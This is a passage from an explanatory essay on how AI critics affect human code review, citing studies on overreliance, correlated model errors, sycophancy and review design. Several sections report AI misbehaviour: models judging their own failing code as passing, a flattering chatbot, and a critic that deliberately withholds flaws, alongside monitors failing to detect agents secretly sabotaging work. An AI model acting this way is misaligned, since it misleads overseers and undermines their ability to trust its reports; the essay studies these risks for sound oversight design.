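The base-rate problem is especially severe in code review. Suppose 5% of programs are flawed and the reviewer would normally accept them all. An advocate who attacks every program then prevents more errors than it causes only if it is more than 19 times as likely to make the reviewer reject a flawed program as a sound one. Like the threshold for showing an objection, this ratio depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If accepting a flawed program does ten times as much damage as rejecting a sound one, the ratio only has to exceed 1.9.

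Arguing against only the answers that are likely to be wrong would be more efficient. Ma and colleagues suggest having the AI recommend an answer when its confidence is high and analyse the options when its confidence is low. This could work on many of the questions that Xu and colleagues used, because low confidence was a useful warning in their test. The model's own answers were right on only 37.7% of the low-confidence questions, compared with 68.9% of the full test set.

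But this warning failed on the tasks most like AI oversight. Xu and colleagues included three sets of conversations and agent records to be judged for suspicious AI behavior. On these, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On records of AI agents that might be secretly sabotaging their work, it was right only 59% of the time but was still highly confident. A company that used the devil's advocate only for low-confidence answers would leave many of these mistakes unchallenged.

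## When does a critic make reviewers too confident?

GPT-5-mini was highly confident in many of its wrong judgments about sabotage, and a critic can make its reviewer confidently wrong too. The reviewer may check less carefully because the critic agreed or raised no objection. Even a reviewer who checks thoroughly may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Reviewers may also treat the critic's agreement as an independent second opinion when the critic shares the author model's blind spots or leans towards what the reviewer already thought.

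### Does better AI make people careless?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications described people from an international survey that had tested their maths, so each decision had a right answer. One group worked alone. The others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and were told which. The recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, which were practice, but not on the remaining 32.

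| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seconds per application** | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| **Followed the AI's recommendation** | – | 53% | 74% |
| **Correct decisions** | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI followed it more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one. But recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI may just as well have made recruiters more attentive as the better AI made them less so.

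The extra care didn't clearly improve decisions either. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a second measure, which also accounted for their confidence, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that anyone who had simply copied the better AI would have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters who had that AI lost more accuracy by overruling good advice than by accepting bad advice.

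Collins also notes that the instructions differed in tone, describing the company as "very pleased" with the better AI's choices but only "pleased" with the weaker one's. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

The figures for the weaker AI are also hard to reconcile. If recruiters followed it on only 53% of applications and were right on 75%, they must have rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations and almost a third of its correct ones. People who were right 72% of the time on their own would have had to be remarkably good at spotting the AI's errors.

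Dell'Acqua also uses a mathematical model to show how a better AI could lead to worse decisions even if nobody misjudges it. Suppose that checking a program always reveals whether it is flawed, but takes effort that the reviewer weighs at a fifth of the value of a correct decision. Checking is then worthwhile only if their decision would otherwise have more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If 25% of the programs that the critic passes are flawed, the reviewer checks them all and makes no mistakes. If a better critic lowers that share to 15%, the reviewer stops checking and accepts all the programs it passes, including the flawed ones. The reviewer knows the risk and has decided that checking isn't worth the effort, so they aren't overconfident, though the company that has to live with the flaws might prefer that they check.

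The recruiters always received a recommendation, whereas a code critic often raises no objection. Evidence is mixed on how much this silence lowers reviewers' vigilance (the fall from *v*₀ to *v* in the earlier formula). The students watching the gauge caught nearly all the failures their alarm missed, but the developers who started from ChatGPT's review seem to have found few of the issues it left out.

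### Agreement that contains no information

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, measured how an AI's agreement affects people's confidence. They had 81 people read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses for each and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. An AI voice then recommended a diagnosis, and the participants chose and rated again. The researchers scripted the voice to agree with four of each person's choices and contradict the other four, regardless of what the person chose.

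When the AI agreed with people's diagnoses, their average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42. When it contradicted them, average confidence hardly changed (4.42 to 4.34), even though people switched to another diagnosis in 46% of those cases. Two opposite changes partly offset each other: people who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points of confidence, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. People whose final diagnosis matched the AI's therefore gained confidence, whether or not they had agreed with it at first.

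The participants couldn't know that the agreement was scripted, and someone who believes an AI is usually right should become more confident when it agrees. The experiment shows how much confidence an uninformative "I agree" can create. The researchers, who are not doctors, wrote the cases themselves and didn't designate any answer as correct, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's diagnosis got worse.

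People also settled on a final answer faster when the AI agreed with them, taking 2.7 seconds on average compared with 6.0 when it contradicted them. Nobody made a second decision without getting a recommendation, so this could mean that agreement made people hasty or that contradiction made them stop and think. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agreement did reinforce errors. Pathologists who misjudged how much of a sample was tumour tended to keep their estimate when an AI repeated it.

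### Twenty minutes of research

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people the time and the tools to check an AI's answers. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks, again on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants:

1. stated how likely each answer was to be right;
2. read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then gave new probabilities;
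3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI;
4. gave their final probabilities.

Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right (its actual accuracy was 75%). Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. One question was how to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban. For this question, the list included looking up the two competing verbs, which GPT-4 had translated as "cry" and "scream".

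After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers also scored 73%. The researchers paid $17.50 a question for this checking, and it left people no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers than they had been just after reading them, even when the answers were wrong. A later group, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, showed the same pattern. The research was of some use, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But the list of suggested points seems to have done slight harm, because people who had it gained less confidence in right answers than people without it, and just as much in wrong ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely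 to help, so a better list might have done better.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever any part of it proved correct. This is reasonable up to a point. Suppose an answer makes five claims, all true if the answer is right and exactly one false if it is wrong. A reviewer who starts 75% sure that the answer is right checks two claims at random and finds both true. The reviewer should now be 83% sure, even if the answer is actually wrong.

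But 40% of the people who check a wrong answer this way will find the false claim, and their belief in the answer will drop to zero. Average belief in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 50%, but in the experiment it rose. Either people misjudged what they found, or the websites they visited were misleading on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-4 presumably learned from many of the same websites. If it is right, searching the web was a less independent check than it seemed.

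### Ten checks that count as one

A reviewer may ask several critics in case one has a blind spot, but their agreement can make the reviewer too confident if they all share it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) imagine an AI agent that writes ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. The papers would make a strong case if they were independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

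The same reasoning applies to critics, and some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose 5% of programs are flawed, and each critic misses half of the flaws but never raises a false alarm. In the last row of the table, 40% of all flaws are of a kind that every critic misses, and the critics' other misses are independent.

| Who has found nothing | Chance that the program is flawed |
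|---|---|
| Nobody has checked | 5% |
| One critic | 2.6% |
| Ten critics with independent misses | 0.005% |
| Ten critics with a shared blind spot | 2.1% |

When critics share a blind spot, adding nine more reduces the risk by only half a percentage point. A reviewer who assumes the critics err independently will believe the risk is about 400 times smaller than it is.

Bowkis and colleagues list several reasons to expect such blind spots. AI agents share training data and sometimes the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), their human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods. They argue this without measuring it, but other researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes.

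*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to mark another's. This counted shared mistakes as correct, so it overrated models that were weaker than the marker.

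The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Confidence may not reveal shared errors either. In a small comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in their shared wrong answers.

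These figures probably overstate the problem for critics. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and one of them is often tempting to everybody, whereas a critic reading a long program can make many more kinds of mistake.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

A critic may also be too lenient towards work that resembles its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

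All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias very slightly, so the models were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning rather than to the name. But doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so a model that disagreed with the other seven may sometimes have been right.

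*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this uncertainty by using criteria that a computer can check. In one experiment, twelve models judged whether programs had passed particular tests. When a program had actually failed a test, eight of the twelve models were significantly more likely to say it had passed if they had written the program themselves. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own programs as with other models' programs. Its error rate on its own failures cannot exceed 100%, so its rate on other models' failures must have been at most about 5%. GPT-5 therefore judged other models' code strictly and its own much more leniently, which is a concern for any company that uses the same model to write and review code.

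### An assistant that takes the user's side

An AI can also reassure people by supplying arguments for what they already think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one told to be more flattering, or none at all, and made their decision.

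The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet it didn't push people further in that direction. Participants who had leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

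The likely reason is that the chatbot still told people things they hadn't considered. In tasks with a right answer, it made them somewhat more accurate (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more confident (by 0.14). Those figures are on different scales, so we can't tell from them whether the extra confidence was justified. But the more flattering chatbot brought people together less. Its gap between 'supporting' and 'opposing' arguments was 59 points, and its effect on decisions was too small to distinguish from having no chatbot.

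This is fairly good evidence that a slanted assistant need not entrench people's views. It is less reassuring about critics, because a reviewer who leans towards accepting a program may need to hear about one particular flaw, and other useful points won't make up for it if the critic omits it.

### A critic that withholds a flaw

The most serious omission would be a deliberate one, where the critic detects a flaw and doesn't report it. Training usually reduces ordinary blind spots, and a critic's record on known flaws gives a rough idea of what it misses. Both offer little reassurance if the critic is choosing what to report. The flaws it reports reveal nothing about the ones it withholds, and the more capable it is, the more its good work elsewhere will persuade reviewers that there are no flaws when it reports none.

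Recchia and colleagues give a reason to doubt that reviewers would notice. Drawing out contradictions exposed some of the model's errors in their first study, but it would probably fail against a model that is good at deception.

None of the experiments above tested reviewers with a critic of this kind. The closest is the one by Jones and colleagues, in which people who never learned the right answers did not become more wary of an assistant that always misled them. But that assistant argued for falsehoods, which gave people something to question, and they don't have that when a critic leaves something out.

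### Can a different model or more evidence restore independence?

A company can instead choose a critic unrelated to the author model. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Each model reviewed its own programs and the other's, and the table shows how the reviews affected the programs.

| Author | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
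|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 |

An outside reviewer was slightly better than Codex itself at reviewing Codex's programs, but an outside reviewer left Claude's programs significantly worse than no review did. The numbers are small, but a reviewer's skill seems to matter at least as much as its independence. A different model usually differs in ability too, so the two are hard to separate, as *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges about its own comparison of reviewers.

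Results are similar for panels of models. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different model families, self-preference fell but did not disappear. The improvement came mainly from including good judges and less from the variety of families.

Sometimes no available model is a good enough critic. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed 2,180 programs by various AI authors. Half of the programs were wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Even the best reviewer was at most 15 percentage points more likely to reject a wrong program than a correct one. A company that replaced a lenient reviewer with a strict one would get many more objections but be hardly any better at telling wrong programs from correct ones.

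Evidence from outside the models has better support, if it bears directly on the question. Word-for-word quotes made people more accurate in the DeepMind experiment, but in the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who did open-ended web research were no more accurate than if they had copied the AI. For code, a reviewer can often run a test, such as trying to open a file in `/safedir_old`. The result doesn't depend on any model's judgment, but a test reveals only the kind of flaw somebody thought to look for.

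## How should a review with an AI critic be arranged and tested?

A test settles an objection only if someone runs it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied why some critiques improved a verdict while others had no effect. Their judges were AI models, so the results are only a rough guide to how people would behave.

A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A copy of the same model then acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker judge model read the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

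The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised this score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points. In the other two, it made no significant difference (+1.4 and −0.2 points). One of the 14-point gains, for the larger Qwen pairing, fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, mainly because the judge then did better without a critic.

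The table shows how often the judge was wrong when working alone, how often the critic's verdict was wrong, and how often the judge was wrong after reading one critique.

| Critic and judge | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge with one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (code)** | 22% | 11% | 11% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (puzzles)** | 24% | 9% | 9% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (puzzles)** | 37% | 22% | 20% |
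| **gpt-oss-120B and 20B (code)** | 17% | 20% | 18% |
| **Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code)** | 25% | 24% | 23% |

In the first three rows, the critic was much more accurate than the judge, and the judge improved to about the critic's level. In the last two rows, the critic had little or nothing to add. Even in the successful pairings, a developer could have dropped the judge and used the critic's verdict with almost no loss of accuracy. A separate judge might still protect against a dishonest critic, but the experiment didn't test that.

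The judges also differed in how often they did their own checking. In the successful pairings, they did some in 78% to 100% of the sampled correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did some in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less when it had a critic.

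Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. But both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. Another model, Claude Opus, decided what counted as checking, and no person had verified its ratings.

### One objection checked, another dismissed

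One of the programming problems is to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. With three nodes, the only possible totals are 5, from a root with two children (3 + 1 + 1), and 6, from a chain (3 + 2 + 1). In general, the smallest total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected small totals only if they were below *n*. It therefore accepted *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and built a tree with a total of 5.

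Without a critic, the judge traced the three examples from the problem statement and one tiny tree, marked them all correct and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge read that the lower limit was wrong, so it could check that limit instead of searching the whole program. It derived the correct limit itself, traced the program with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and rejected it.

In another problem, the correct answer for *n* = 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic objected that the program failed on this input, but wrongly said it would print 0. The judge, from the gpt-oss pairing, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for *n* = 0 and printed 1. It accepted the program with 99% confidence, although running it once on this input would have exposed the flaw.

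Longer arguments would probably not have helped. In the three successful pairings, the verdicts of judges who read a full debate with rebuttals matched, in 94% to 99% of cases, those of judges who read only the opening critique. For Claude Opus, the full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle, compared with $0.76 for a single critique. A company that wants a better verdict on one output should therefore spend money on checking the first objection before paying for a second round. Rebuttals might still be useful for training models, but the researchers did not test this.

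### Asking for a judgment first

Delaying the AI's opinion is one way to make people think for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to force them to think: choosing an answer first with the option to revise it after seeing the suggestion, clicking to see the suggestion, or waiting 30 seconds for it.

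| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Meals the AI got wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Meals the AI got right (estimated)** | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is a rough calculation from the other two. Forcing people to think prevented many mistakes when the AI was wrong, but seems to have caused some when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think still did much worse than people who had no AI.

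The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports interrupting people but doesn't favor asking for a judgment first over the other two designs. A better reason to ask for a judgment first is that it leaves a record. If a reviewer accepts a program, then rejects it after reading the critique, the company can see what the critique changed, whereas with a 30-second wait it sees only the final decision.

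Later results are mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, whether or not this made them more accurate. Someone who began at 30% and saw an AI estimate of 50% would typically end near 40%. They moved further towards it under time pressure, when companies are most likely to want a critic.

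Forcing can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar difference on their hardest measure, which required choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

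Some systems already ask reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for assessing documents such as research papers. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before the tool shows it side by side with the AI's and the relevant passages. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a paper but did not test whether it improves people's decisions.

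An AI can also criticise the reviewer's recorded reasons. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026), people predicted house prices and explained their reasoning, which an AI then checked for gaps and conflicts. This reduced over-reliance compared with more traditional AI help, but it was more mentally demanding and may have made people ignore more good advice. Like a devil's advocate aimed at the reviewer, this approach has the drawback of challenging sound judgments too.

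Judge models also need protection from earlier opinions. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), information about a previous evaluation significantly shifted the scores of seven of eight models. In a follow-up with GPT-4.1, neither a warning nor an instruction to reason step by step reduced the effect. The developer can instead leave the earlier score out of the prompt.

### What does the extra step cost?

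Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the AI's output need not take longer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) compared radiology sessions in which the AI's findings appeared at the start with sessions in which people first recorded a provisional decision. Recording a decision first did not increase the time people spent, perhaps because they had to look at the image anyway.

A first look takes extra time for a code reviewer who would otherwise have read only the critique. At two minutes per program, a first look at 1,000 programs takes 33 hours, almost as much as the 38 hours it took to check all 230 objections in the earlier example. To save time, a team could limit the first judgment to a provisional verdict and the line that worries the reviewer most, or ask for a first judgment only on risky changes.

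In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight sleep-medicine professionals mark brief sleep disturbances in overnight recordings, with an AI helping either from the start or only as a check afterwards. The later check produced more accurate counts but took longer, and most participants preferred help from the start. The study is small, and it measured accuracy mainly against the same standard used to train the AI, which favours reviewers who follow the AI.

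The annoyance may be modest on average. Participants in the meal experiment rated how much they would like to use the system at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without. The difference was not significant, though they found the forcing designs more complex. But people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. As in the RiskComp experiment, reviewers' ratings are therefore a poor guide to which design helps them most.

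### Objections that a reviewer can test

Whether people check an objection depends partly on how much work it takes. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A critic should therefore do as much of the work of checking as it can. For the file-path function, it could write:

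- **Input:** a request for a file in `/safedir_old`
- **Required result:** the function refuses
- **Predicted result:** the function opens the file
- **Reason:** line 12 compares characters instead of folder names

The reviewer can run this in a minute. The required result and the critic's prediction need separate lines because the critic may be wrong about one and right about the other. In the *n* = 0 case, the required output was 1, the critic predicted 0, and the program printed 4. A reviewer who compared only the prediction with the printed output might dismiss the objection, even though the program was faulty.

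Running the code also guards against invented objections. Critics wrongly objected to a correct answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of programming problems but in fewer than 2% of puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think the rate is higher for code because a false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that can't run it. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but didn't reduce a counter that the program reduces at the end of each step. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

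Requiring every critic to provide a failing input could lead critics to invent bugs. Elasky and colleagues' original instructions told the judge to construct its own counterexample. In one case, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge invented a bug that the line above had already prevented. The critic should be free to approve the output, and any test it proposes should run automatically before the reviewer sees the objection.

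This filter can't handle every objection. For example, "The function should not accept free-form paths at all" may be good advice, but no single test input can prove it. A team that discards every objection that lacks a test will lose criticism of the design, so it should show these objections separately and label them as opinions.

### Evidence first, and only where the critic is useful

The reviewer should see the evidence before any verdict. The DeepMind raters did best when shown only quotes, although that advantage disappeared with practice. In code review, the reviewer should see the failing input and the relevant line first, with "reject this program" either hidden or shown last.

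The sleep study gives some further support for showing evidence. When the AI served as a later check, professionals who could see which signals had influenced it were about 30% better at marking individual disturbances than those who saw only its suggestions. The study had eight participants, so the size of that benefit is very uncertain.

A company also has to decide which outputs to send to the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) recommends a trial on a small set of cases with known answers. The company first checks whether the critic is more accurate than the judge alone, then reads some of the judge's decisions to see whether the judge tested the objections. According to the paper, more rounds of argument probably won't help if either check fails.

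The company should run this trial with human reviewers separately for different kinds of work. A critic might be better than the reviewers at finding unsafe file paths but worse at spotting errors in the company's own payment rules. The company could then use the critic only on code that handles file paths. Each trial needs enough flawed programs to show a difference between the critic and the reviewers. If 5% of programs are flawed, a sample of 200 contains only about ten flawed programs, and a critic that catches seven of them is not clearly better than a reviewer who catches five.

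Sorting cases by the critic's confidence is easier, but GPT-5-mini's confidence did not predict its accuracy on the oversight tasks described earlier. Whatever rule the company uses, it should also send a random sample of the remaining cases for careful human review to find out what the rule misses.

### An improvement that lets more flaws through

To find out whether all this works, a company should compare four sets of decisions on the same outputs:

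1. **Reviewers alone**, with as much time as the team gets, including the time spent on checking objections.
2. **The critic alone**, giving a yes-or-no verdict without a written critique.
3. **Simple deference**, a rule that rejects every output with an objection and accepts the rest.
4. **Reviewers with the critic**, under the planned arrangement.

The second and third can differ because a model's verdict may be more accurate than its written critiques, as OpenAI found with summaries. If the team isn't more accurate than both, the reviewers are not improving on the AI's accuracy.

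Beating all of them is still not enough. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs are flawed. The critic objects to 40 flawed programs and 90 sound ones, and its yes-or-no verdicts match its objections. These invented figures show how many decisions reviewers get right:

| Critic's response | Programs | Right without the critic | Right with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True objection** | 40 | 20 | 34 |
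| **Miss** | 60 | 30 | 9 |
| **False alarm** | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| **Correct silence** | 810 | 729 | 794 |
| **All programs** | 1,000 | 860 | 909 |

With the critic, the reviewers' accuracy rises from 86% to 90.9%. By itself, the critic judges 850 programs correctly, so the team is more accurate than either the reviewers or the critic alone, which is the usual definition of complementarity. But the reviewers now catch only 43 of the 100 flaws, down from 50 without the critic.

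The overall figure doesn't show this because most programs are sound. When the critic raises no objection, reviewers accept more programs. This adds 65 correct decisions on sound programs, but it also leads reviewers to accept 21 flawed programs that they would have rejected alone. On the 150 programs where the critic was wrong, reviewers' accuracy falls from 74% to 54%.

Whether the critic is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Here the team lets through seven more flaws but wrongly rejects 56 fewer sound programs. The critic therefore makes the review worse if a missed flaw does more than eight times as much harm as a wrongly rejected program, which is likely for a security hole.

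*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) comes close to this kind of analysis. It tested an AI that helps people check whether a request for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, meets the legal requirements. The researchers counted cases where people with the AI followed a wrong recommendation and people without it had been right, and cases where people with the AI accepted a correct recommendation and people without it had been wrong. The second kind was more common, and people caught most of the AI's mistakes. A company can use the same two counts, but should also add up the cost of the errors.

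Reviewers also need an option to say that they are unsure, so that a test can detect whether the AI makes them use it less. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, the figure with advice rose only to 7%. If escalation is part of the reviewer's job, a critic that discourages it may do damage that a test with only "accept" and "reject" can't detect.

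### Planting flaws

The test needs outputs whose flaws the researchers already know. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of sound and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law, surgery and Lojban. Experts have marked or described the error in most of the flawed solutions. The largest dataset, Python650, has about 1,300 examples and includes arguments for and against programs, so researchers can use it to study both sound and mistaken criticism.

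These annotations let a researcher check whether someone rejected an output for the right reason. A reviewer who rejects the file-path function because they dislike its variable names has made the correct decision, but the programmer may rename the variables and leave the flaw in place. About 300 of the Python650 arguments reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model that Recchia and colleagues tested identified the error in these arguments only 40% of the time, and the human experts identified it 26% of the time. Experts often disagreed about these cases, so some may have no clear answer.

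A company should check that the test's expected answers are correct before concluding that the critic is wrong. Elasky and colleagues used AI models to examine 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a popular set of Python problems, and flagged quality issues in 646. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the automatic test expected nine, so a critic that defended the correct program would have been marked wrong.

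Most ready-made datasets also contain far too many flaws. Half of the solutions in some of the *FindTheFlaws* sets are flawed, and so were three of the five tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested prompts for people reviewing AI-written documents. Flaws this common may change how carefully people search, as in the X-ray trial described earlier. The 2026 experiment did include error-free tasks and record people's opinions before and after each prompt, and both practices are worth copying.

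A test with a realistic share of flawed programs needs many reviews. To detect a fall from 50% to 43% in the share of flaws caught, a simple comparison of two groups needs roughly 800 flawed programs in each. If 10% of programs are flawed, that means about 8,000 reviews per group. The company can reduce this number by comparing different critiques on a set in which many programs are flawed, then planting a smaller number of known flaws in normal work to see whether reviewers still look for them. It should tell reviewers that it plants flaws, and must remove every one before the code goes into use.

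The critic must miss some of the planted flaws, and in those cases the reviewer should see the critic's usual "no objections" message. If reviewers see only cases with an objection, the test leaves out the situation where a critic is most likely to make them careless. The test should also include sound programs without objections, because otherwise reviewers could learn that "no objections" means a hidden flaw.

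### Testing again after practice

A test on the first afternoon can't show what reviewers will do once they know the critic. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They propose measuring four effects. With invented figures for the tenth week of a trial, these could be:

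| Reviewer's experience | Share of flaws caught in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Never had the critic | 50% |
| Gets the critic for the first time | 60% |
| Has had the critic since week 1 | 53% |
| Had the critic for nine weeks, then lost it | 42% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points. Habituation, the change that comes from repeated use, reduces this by 7 points, leaving a global effect of 3 points. Reviewers who lose the critic score 8 points lower than those who never had it, so the skilling effect is −8 points. A one-day test would show only the 10-point gain, and the company would not learn that its reviewers become worse at working alone.

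To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the algorithm throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Switching the critic on and off at random for each program can give misleading results, because a reviewer who has grown used to the critic may also search less carefully on the programs without it. In their mathematics, they assume that the algorithm stays the same during the trial. A company should therefore keep the same critic until the trial ends and then test any new version, because after an update halfway through it couldn't tell whether the reviewers or the critic had changed.
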